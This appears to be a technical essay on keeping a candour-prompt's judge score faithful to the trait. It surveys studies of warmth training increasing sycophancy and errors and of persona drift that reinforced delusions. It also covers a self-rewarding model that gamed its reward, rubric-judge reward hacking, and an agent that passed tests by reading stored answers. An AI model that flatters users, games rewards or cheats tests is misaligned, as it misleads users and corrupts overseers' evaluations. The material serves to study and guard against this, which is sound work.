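Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to reply more warmly. By warmth they mean how far a reply leads users to infer good intentions. The researchers took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content, and trained the models on the results. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), describes the score they used to check the effect. It asks how much more likely a small language model, GPT-2, finds a text after a close relationship than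 after a distant one. In simplified form:

$$\text{warmth}(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{“The friend said”})}{P(y \mid \text{“The stranger said”})}$$

No reward guided this training, so the models had no score to game. Human raters also found the new replies warmer. By any ordinary standard the models had acquired the trait. They also made more mistakes:

| Test | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
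|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

After allowing for differences between tasks and models, the average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average rise on any of these four tests. When a user's message included a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

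Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but errors still rose by 7.0 points after adjustment for length. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer, so fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth. For instance, the warm rewrites may have softened some corrections.

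The researchers hypothesize that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and that models learn the two habits together from human text. If so, the errors would be hard to prevent by improving the warmth score, since they would come with the trait even if the score were perfectly valid.

Prompting a model to be warm can also increase its errors, even without changing its weights. In the earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the warmth instructions to Qwen 32B and Llama 70B as a system prompt. The rise in errors was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, but it reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama when users stated a wrong belief. A developer who adds "be warm" to a candour prompt may therefore get an assistant that agrees with the forecast of 200 café customers a day. General ability tests probably wouldn't reveal the problem,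 because the fine-tuned warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop by the smallest model.

### New users and long conversations

A finished prompt stays the same while users' messages change, and the warmth experiments show how much this can matter. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the test questions, the gap in errors between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points, and anger and happiness made no clear difference. The models did not change between these tests. Comparing them only on neutral questions would have underestimated the warm models' extra errors with sad users by more than a third.

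The candour prompt could have the same problem. The developer wrote the twenty questions imagining users who want an opinion on a plan. If the assistant becomes popular with people who have just lost a job, "name the biggest risk" may produce replies that neither they nor the developer would call candour.

Long conversations are another untested setting. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, researchers had Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 play 275 roles and found a direction in the models' internal activations that runs from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and evaluator, to ghosts and hermits. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations with vulnerable users and in philosophical discussions about AI consciousness. In some cases they began to reinforce delusions. When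 the researchers kept the activations within their normal range, harmful responses fell by nearly 60 per cent, so the movement along this axis probably contributed to the harm.

An early public case came in 2023, when the journalist Kevin Roose talked to Microsoft's Bing chatbot for two hours. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts how the chatbot became more and more bizarre, said it wanted to hack other computers, and encouraged Roose to leave his wife.

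Neither case measured a trait like candour, and the three models in the study were smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even so, both cases give reason to doubt that a trait stays constant over a conversation. The developer's score comes only from first replies. If a user defends the café plan through ten messages, the model may say at the start that nothing supports the customer figure, and at the end that the user knows their market best.

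### When the judge or the rubric changes

The meaning of a score can also change while the replies stay the same, when the judge changes. The clearest evidence is the essay-grading study in which moving from one version of Claude to the next lowered the average grade by 133 points out of 1,000. A drop that large is easy to see, but it is harder to notice when a new judge gives the same average and prefers different replies. Suppose the old judge gave 4.4 to a prompt that produces detailed warnings and 4.1 to one that produces short verdicts, and the new judge reverses the two scores. The average is still 4.25 and the rubric is still titled "candour", but the next search will build on the prompt that produces short verdicts.

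A developer can cause a similar change by revising the rubric to fit past winners. Suppose the developer notices that the highest-scoring replies all open with the bad news, and adds "states the problem in the first sentence" to the list of signs of candor. The next search produces more such replies, many of them short, so the developer adds brevity too. Each revision looks reasonable but is based on replies that the previous rubric selected. A reply that first asks whether the user has signed a lease, and then gives a well-founded warning, loses points under the new rubric even though it may be the most candid of all.

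Scoring the first and the latest prompt with both rubrics makes the change visible. These numbers are invented:

| | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Latest prompt | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The developer's records would show a rise from 3.9 to 4.6. Under the first rubric the replies improved by only 0.1, and under the revised one by 1.2. We can't tell from the table which figure is closer to the truth, because the first rubric may have been the worse one. For example, the original candour rubric penalised unsupported praise but not unsupported criticism, and a revision that fixed this would bring the score closer to the trait. The evidence behind a revision matters. User complaints about invented problems are evidence about what users need from a candid adviser, whereas a feature shared by past winners is mostly evidence about the previous rubric.

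### A model that rates itself

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) used no rubric, and the judge changed at every step because it was the model in training. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts. Most were questions about the model itself, including its welfare and its views on AI risk, and some were moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model to name its own reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and used that number as the reward for the answer. In half of the runs, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, Zhong only asked what reward it would give its answer. The rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number, so the training didn't directly encourage higher ratings.

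Zhong used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares replies to the same prompt, in this case 16 at a time. In its standard form, the training signal for reply $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If all 16 replies get a 9, there is nothing to learn. If one of them gets an 8, its signal is −3.9 and the others get +0.26 each. A single point that the model may have deducted for no reason can therefore push it firmly away from one kind of answer. This may have happened often at the start. Before training, the model gave one clear number in 71 of 248 responses to the plain grading question, and 42 of those were 9s.

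All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved differently. Some claimed human-like feelings. Others professed bliss or love for the universe, wrote as loyal members of the Party, or produced hyphenated nonsense. One purely gamed the reward by learning to announce that its answer was a complete draft worth a full "Band 10/10". Within a run, answers to different questions were largely consistent, so many of the runs seem to have produced a persona of some kind.

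Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and says that most design choices were not tested separately. Many of the trained models also answered "yes" to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious or to have feelings may mean little, and Zhong also reports those results with the models that say yes too often excluded. The experiment used one very small model and asked it about itself, which gave it more room to invent a persona than requests for a recipe would. The experiment suggests that a reward without content can lead almost anywhere, but a judge given even a short description of candour is much more constrained.

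When a reward describes only part of a personality, the model can fill in the rest consistently, in ways the developer didn't choose. *What am I, if not an AI?* reports on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B after reinforcement learning that discouraged them from identifying as language models without specifying what they should be instead. Most of the Mistral runs converged on the same persona, a Catholic American woman. Llama's personas were more varied but mostly rural and working-class Americans. Anthropic leaves much less open for Claude. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, the company confirmed that it trains its models on a document that explains who Claude should be and why.

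### Training traits that are meant to spread

In the goblin case, the rewarded behaviour spread to other situations as a side effect, but such spread can also be the aim. In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They tested whether the model also behaved better in situations the training didn't include.

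Their full paper describes 15 traits and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Given one trait and one domain, a language model wrote a realistic conversation in which the trait is hard to show, and criteria for a good reply. In one example, a user is about to publish a blog post on turmeric for Crohn's disease and asks whether a study that the assistant cited earlier is real. The criteria require the reply to retract the claim clearly and not invent citations. These conversations made up 5 per cent of the reinforcement-learning data, and the rest was standard. A baseline model was trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power, but only on standard data.

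On new conversations covering seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trained model 0.607. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 evaluations that other groups or other OpenAI teams had built independently, on subjects such as deception, cheating on tests and mental health. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. Gains this broad can't be assumed, because scores on different alignment evaluations correlated at only 0.107 on average across earlier OpenAI models.

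Two further experiments give evidence about why the gains spread. One model received only health conversations in its 5 per cent, yet it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on a set of impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model trained on the original trait conversations but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on what the reward favoured and not only on the conversations.

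The trained traits were also harder to undo with a prompt. When the researchers told the baseline to act as a bad medical adviser, its average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice raised both by about 0.09. If this holds for other models, developers will find some personalities harder to reach by prompting than others, depending on what the model's makers have rewarded. The trait-trained model also held up better after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but there the researchers compared it with a model that had undergone no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general.

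A rise on 44 evaluations doesn't guarantee that every trait still means what a user would expect. In one example from the paper, a user with itchy eyes every spring asks for a definite answer and no list of possibilities. The baseline's answer is classic hay fever. The trained model's answer is that hay fever fits best but that the model can't diagnose anyone for certain online. By the researchers' standard the second answer is better calibrated, though some users would call the first more candid. Evaluations of deception and cheating are also unlikely to detect a verbal tic, such as mentioning goblins.

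## How can the score be kept close to the trait?

Each safeguard against gaming and drift catches only some failures. A word search can find mentions of goblins but not invented criticism, and a second judge may give high scores to blunt phrasing, as the first does. The developer therefore has to combine several safeguards, most of which require money or time, or weaken the trait.

### A set level instead of the maximum

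Searching for the prompt with the highest trait score can change the personality more than users want. Courtis and Hu note that users may prefer a subtle shift to the strongest possible one. The search can instead look for the prompt whose score is closest to a chosen level, so that there is no benefit to exceeding it.

Setting a target score limits caricature but doesn't remove bias. In the earlier example, prompts H and J scored 70 and 75 out of 100. With a target of 70, the search picks H, whose score is 65 points of candour and 5 of bias. If the target is 75, it picks J, whose score is only 55 points of candour and 20 of bias from announcing its bluntness.

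The developer also needs a way to reach a requested trait score. *Persona Dosing* fitted a rising curve to the trait scores at several steering strengths and used it to choose the strength for each requested score. On new questions, the average scores missed the requested ones by 4.7 to 6.2 points out of 100, depending on the model. These figures cover only the requested scores that the curve could reach. For Gemma 3 4B, which had the smallest error, the curve could reach 14 out of 28.

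A prompt can state the level. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, wrote a number for each Big Five trait into the prompt, and the models' questionnaire scores usually correlated with these numbers at more than 0.85. But scores can rise with the requested numbers without matching them. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, tested the same kind of prompt on three models and found typical errors of 18 to 25 points out of 100, compared with about 29 for always answering 50. A developer who writes "candour: 60 out of 100" therefore still has to measure the result and adjust the wording.

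The developer also needs to define "moderate". *SAC* (2025) scores a trait's intensity from 1 to 5 as the average of five dimensions, which include how often the trait appears and how deep it goes. An assistant that hides half of the serious problems could get the same average as one that mentions all of them gently. For candour, the developer probably wants the assistant to mention every serious problem and hold back only on minor ones.

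### Quality alongside the trait

A search that rewards only the trait can damage everything else in the reply. One simple protection is to set a minimum standard that every candidate must meet. Hoppe and colleagues excluded any steering setting that raised perplexity by more than 50 per cent. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. This check needs no judge, but a fluent, useless reply can easily pass it.

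*Persona Dosing* required an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100, as rated by a judge. The researchers chose the strongest settings that met this limit on ten questions, then tested those settings on ten other questions. All three traits still met the limit on Gemma, but only two did on Qwen3 8B and one on Llama 3.1 8B. A quality limit therefore needs to be checked again on questions that weren't used to choose the settings.

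Cho and colleagues put quality and the trait into a single reward. FATE-5 trains a model in two stages rather than only refining a prompt. The user specifies a number from 0 to 100 for each Big Five trait. In the first stage, the researchers trained a small network to turn these numbers into a soft prompt, a sequence of 64 vectors that the model receives in place of words. The network learned from about 46,000 conversation examples and from questionnaire answers that fit the requested profile. This stage made the traits easier to recognise but the conversation less natural.

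The second stage was meant to repair the damage. For each of 200 random profiles, the model wrote five candidate utterances. A judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rated the naturalness of each one and estimated the speaker's profile. The reward for utterance $y$ was

$$r(y) = \nu(y) - \lambda \, d\big(\hat{b}(y),\, b\big)$$

where $\nu$ is naturalness from 0 to 100, $b$ is the intended profile and $\hat{b}$ is the judge's estimate. The distance $d$ is the root mean square of the five gaps between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. The best and worst candidates for each profile formed a pair, and the researchers used these pairs to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

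When $\lambda = 1$, a reply with naturalness 80 and distance 30 scores 50, while one with naturalness 65 and distance 10 scores 55. The two tie at $\lambda = 0.75$, and below that the more natural reply scores higher. The reward penalizes overshooting the profile as much as falling short of it, so it contains a target level as well as a quality score.

In a test of the result, two copies of the model with different profiles talked to each other. Judges rated how natural the conversation was and picked the speaker who showed more of a given trait. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

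| Version | Usable pairs (of 200) | Trait accuracy (%) | Naturalness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | – | 71.3 | 37.5 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 37 | 62.7 | 19.4 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 198 | 75.3 | 43.0 |
| $\lambda = 2$ | 200 | 78.7 | 32.5 |

Doubling $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 raised accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered naturalness by 10.5. Yet rewarding naturalness alone ($\lambda = 0$) cut naturalness by about half. Cho and colleagues explain that the judge rated naturalness on only five levels, so for most profiles all five candidates tied and provided no training signal. The experiment therefore shows that a coarse score can ruin a reward even if the judge's ratings are sensible, but not what a finer naturalness score would have done alone.

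A response can sound natural and still be wrong, so a candour prompt also needs a test of whether the advice is correct, including when users state a false belief, as in the warmth experiments.

### Judges that the search never used

A search adapts to the biases of the judge that scores it, so a different judge should score the final result. In FATE-5, a Llama judge supplied the reward, while GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the test conversations. The 5.5-point gain in naturalness from the second stage is therefore unlikely to result from the Llama judge's biases.

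Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a separate panel can reveal. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same list. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

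| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A better training judge greatly reduced the problem but didn't end it. The most common error, at about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. A candour judge could make the same mistake with "states the problem plainly and gives the reason", so each criterion should cover only one thing.

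A panel that judges answers by the training rubric can't find faults in the rubric itself. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger training judge for medicine, a panel of three models given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent was for being correct or avoiding something. The researchers suggest this imbalance as a plausible cause but haven't tested it directly.

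The candour rubric similarly lacks a penalty for unsupported criticism. The developer should add one, and should also ask a judge that doesn't see the rubric which of two replies would help the user more. The main drawback is the extra model calls, which stay few if the separate judges score only shortlisted candidates.

### Held-out questions and tasks

A prompt can overfit the questions it was tuned on even if the judge is perfect, and testing it on those questions can greatly inflate its score. In one experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy was 95.3 per cent when the optimiser received the test examples as feedback and 73.4 per cent when it didn't.

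The set also has to be large enough. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but they differed by 8.34 percentage points, or ten examples, on 120 held-out examples.

New questions may still be too easy a test if they cover topics already used in the optimization. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve the citations of an agent that writes research reports, and no topic appeared in more than one set of tasks. On the 24 tasks used to choose between prompts, the score rose by 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 500 tasks from 254 other topics, it rose by 0.079, and it fell on 147 of those tasks.

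Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap came from picking a prompt that scored well by chance on a small set with a noisy judge. Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key for training questions, which suggested memorisation, but the key didn't raise the score even on those questions. Text that looks suspicious in a prompt can therefore have no effect, and finding out requires a test.

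Prompt length is another imperfect warning sign. According to *TextReg* (2026), prompts that fit their training data too closely often grow longer and collect narrow instructions. Such a prompt may do well on new examples from the same source but fail on a related task. In the search by Lumer and colleagues, the two longest candidates scored worse than the winner, and a handwritten version of the winning recipe reproduced most of the gain. A developer steering towards candour should hold out whole subjects, such as health and travel, and try a short handwritten version of the winning prompt.

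### Forbidding the trait's name

Banning "candid", "honest" and "blunt" from the prompt and the replies stops the assistant from earning points by announcing the trait. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. Announcing a personality raised a classifier's scores in the P4 experiments, and Dai and colleagues obtained strong profiles from an optimiser that wasn't allowed to name the trait. But they didn't run the same search without the ban, so the ban's effect is unknown.

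A ban on naming the trait would also rule out some effective prompts. Draft F, the best in the first round, begins "Give honest feedback", and for large models a plain sentence naming the trait can work as well as an optimised profile. It is better to let the prompt name the trait and have a program delete announcements such as "I'll be blunt" from a copy of each reply before the judge scores it. A reply that still contains the warning about the marathon keeps its points. The optimiser can produce synonyms that are not on the list of banned words, so the developer will have to extend the list.

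### Stopping early

A developer can stop Profile-LLM's searches early to get a milder trait. Stopping early can also protect against over-optimisation, but the developer can't tell when to stop from the score that drives the search. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the weak judge's reward was still at or near its highest when training ended. But the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

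*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a practical method. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers, and the researchers track the gap. The warning sign is a gap that widens, since a constant one only reflects severity. In a candour search, the invented figures might look like this:

| Round | Search judge | Second judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
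| 0 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

The developer should go back to the prompt from round 4 or even round 2, since a difference of 0.1 may be noise. Once the second judge's scores have been used to decide when to stop, they can't also serve as an independent final test, because they helped determine which prompt was chosen. The evidence for this method comes from training model weights. The method should also work for prompts, because it only compares scores, but a prompt search moves in jumps, so one bad round doesn't mean the next will be worse.

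### Searching the winners for over-used words

OpenAI found its goblin problem by comparing replies to the same tasks. A developer can run a similar check in an afternoon by counting every word and short phrase in the replies under the winning prompt and under the plain one. Suppose "hard truth" appears in 62 of 200 replies under the winning prompt and in 1 of 200 under the plain one. The developer deletes the phrase, changes nothing else, and has the judge score the replies again. If the average falls from 4.4 to 3.9, the phrase had raised it by half a point.

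This would probably have exposed the shortcut in Wahi's document-review system, which put the same preamble in front of every explanation. When a program compares thousands of phrases, some will differ by chance, so the developer should confirm a suspicious one on new replies. A word count also misses habits that are worded differently each time, such as finding a fault in every plan.

### Blind human comparison

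As a last check, people should compare replies without knowing which prompt produced them. Cho and colleagues recruited 59 online workers to rate ten conversations from each of five methods, all on Llama 3 8B. The workers saw the speakers labelled only as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", and they saw a description of the trait, such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic", instead of its name.

Besides prompting and FATE-5, the methods were activation steering; PsychAdapter, which adds trained vectors inside the model; and DPG, which generates small changes to the model's weights. The table compares the workers with the three test judges. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 100.

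| Method | Naturalness: judges | Naturalness: people | Trait accuracy: judges | Trait accuracy: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 39.4 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 73.3 |
| Activation steering | 2.6 | 20.2 | 77.3 | 78.5 |
| PsychAdapter | 14.7 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 71.2 |
| DPG | 33.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| FATE-5 | 43.0 | 67.8 | 75.3 | 78.7 |

The judges rated FATE-5 as more natural than plain prompting, while people rated it as less natural. Even so, the two sets of naturalness ratings correlated at 0.84 across the 50 conversations, which Cho and colleagues take as support for using judges where they had no human ratings.

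These results are compatible. Much of the correlation probably comes from bad conversations, since both groups found steering by far the least natural. The five averages in the table correlate at 0.93, even though the top two methods are in the wrong order. After a few rounds, a prompt search compares only good candidates, and a correlation that includes terrible ones is weak evidence of how well a judge can rank the good ones.

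The disagreement may be partly due to chance. The judges' averages cover 100 conversations per method, but the human averages cover only ten. If conversations made by the same method differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of 6.7, about the size of the human gap of 6.6. The workers gave 984 ratings, or about 20 per conversation, so we know very well how people felt about each method's ten conversations but much less about the method itself. Rating 300 conversations three times each would have required slightly fewer ratings, and we would have learned more about the methods.

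There is another reason to doubt the judges' order. In a separate comparison, Cho and colleagues tried a differently worded plain prompt with the same numbers, and the same judges gave it 46.2 for naturalness, higher than FATE-5. So FATE-5's lead over prompting in naturalness depended on the prompt's wording. FATE-5 is stronger on the trait, where the judges scored it above both plain prompts and people scored it above the one they rated.

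These results don't show that FATE-5 gamed its reward, because the judges in the table didn't supply that reward. People also never rated the version from before the second stage, so we can't tell whether they would have noticed the improvement that the judges found. The study does support using judges to reject bad prompts and people to choose between the last few. It also gives a reason not to carry a target level from one scale to the other, since people rated the same methods 18 to 39 points higher for naturalness than the judges did.

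FATE-5 also held out questionnaires, training on two and testing on two others, TIPI and BFI-2. On these, the recovered profiles missed the intended ones by 8.9 to 12.4 points, about half the error of plain prompting or less. But BFI-2 extends the Big Five Inventory, which was used in training, and the ten conversation topics in the test appear to be the same ten used in the second stage. The held-out judges are therefore a stronger part of the design than the held-out material.

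### A protocol for the candour prompt

A team of two or three people could apply these safeguards in a few weeks. The last column shows which steps are based on evidence and which on judgement.

| Step | Sample | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete the rubric and set a target | 10 people, 20 questions each | Evidence for penalising unwanted content; judgement for the target |
| 2. Divide the questions by subject | 40 for comments, 80 for selection, 200 for the final test | Evidence for separate subjects and a large final test; judgement for the exact sizes |
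| 3. Check the judge | 100 replies, two people | Evidence for asking for reasons first; judgement for the size |
| 4. Score a plain prompt | 80 questions | Evidence |
| 5. Search, with a second judge | 5 rounds of 8 prompts | Evidence from weight training for the second judge; judgement for the number of rounds |
| 6. Run the final test | 200 questions, a third judge | Evidence |
| 7. Compare blind | 200 pairs, three raters each | Evidence for the need; arithmetic for the size |
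| 8. Release and re-check | 50 stored replies, 50 new ones | Evidence for checking after updates; judgement for the monthly interval |

Before the search, the team adds "invents a problem, or treats a trivial one as serious" to the rubric's counter-signs and sets a target score. For each of 20 questions, ten people read four replies of increasing frankness and choose the one they would like to receive. The target is the judge's average score for the chosen replies, perhaps 4.2.

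The 200 final questions consist of 100 plans with a planted flaw, 50 sound plans, and 50 messages in which the user states a wrong belief. Some of the questions should cover subjects that appear in neither of the other sets. Wahi recommends adding a few cases that no honest system can pass. In one of his tests, agents scored 100 per cent by reading stored answers and 68.1 per cent without access to them, and an impossible case exposed the cheating. For candour, an impossible case is a sound plan whose answer key names a flaw that isn't there. If a prompt gets full marks on it, either the answers have leaked or the judge accepts anything.

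The judge should write its reasons before its score. In Wahi's tests on 54 code repositories, switching to this order raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent, while four rounds of rewriting the rubric had not improved agreement. The gain in agreement with people is less certain because a model had supplied most of those reference scores. The two team members should score their 100 replies separately, and include replies that are warm but evasive or rude but empty.

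If the plain prompt already reaches the target, the team can skip the search and go straight to the final test. Otherwise, the search keeps the prompts closest to the target among those that meet the minimum for coherence. Only the 40 comment questions may appear in feedback to the optimiser. If single replies vary by about 1 point, the best of 40 equally good prompts will score about 0.24 points too high by chance, which is tolerable because the final test uses new questions. After each round, the second judge scores the leading prompt, and the team stops when that judge's score hasn't improved for two rounds.

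Before release, the team tests the winner, a short handwritten version of it, and the plain prompt. With 200 questions the standard error is about 0.07, so an average within 0.2 of the target is a reasonable requirement. This assumes that the third judge agrees with the first about the level, which the team can check on the 100 replies from step 3. The winner should also mention more of the planted flaws than the plain prompt does, criticise no more of the sound plans, and correct at least as many wrong beliefs. The team should run the word search at this stage too.

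In the blind comparison, raters first choose the reply they would rather receive. They then learn of any planted flaw and choose the reply that deals more honestly with the user's situation. Asking in this order shows whether people like a reply only because they don't know what it left out. If the two prompts were equally good, one of them would win 115 or more of the 200 pairs only about 4 per cent of the time, so 115 is a sensible threshold. The cost needn't be high. Cho and colleagues paid $3 for each form of 16 or 17 conversations, or $177 for 59 workers before fees, though a team that wants careful reading should pay more. If the winner doesn't beat the plain prompt, the team should release the plain prompt, which is easier to understand and maintain.

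A prompt is easy to store, compare and withdraw, but Wahi warns that a small change in its wording can have a large effect on behaviour. After release, the team should therefore repeat the final test for every edit, however minor, and use new questions if it has already used the old ones to make decisions.

Once a month, and whenever a provider updates a model, the team has the judge rescore 50 stored replies. If those scores change, the judge has changed. The team then collects replies to 50 new questions, and if only these scores change, the assistant or the mix of questions has changed. *Persona Dosing* shows how far off an old setting can be after an update. Getting a sycophancy score of 60 from Qwen took a steering strength of 1.49 before the steering system was trained further, and 0.87 afterwards. A candour prompt has no strength setting to adjust, so after a comparable change the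 team would have to return to the search. The monthly check should also include about 20 ten-message conversations in which the user keeps defending a bad plan, because none of the earlier steps test whether the assistant is still candid at the end.
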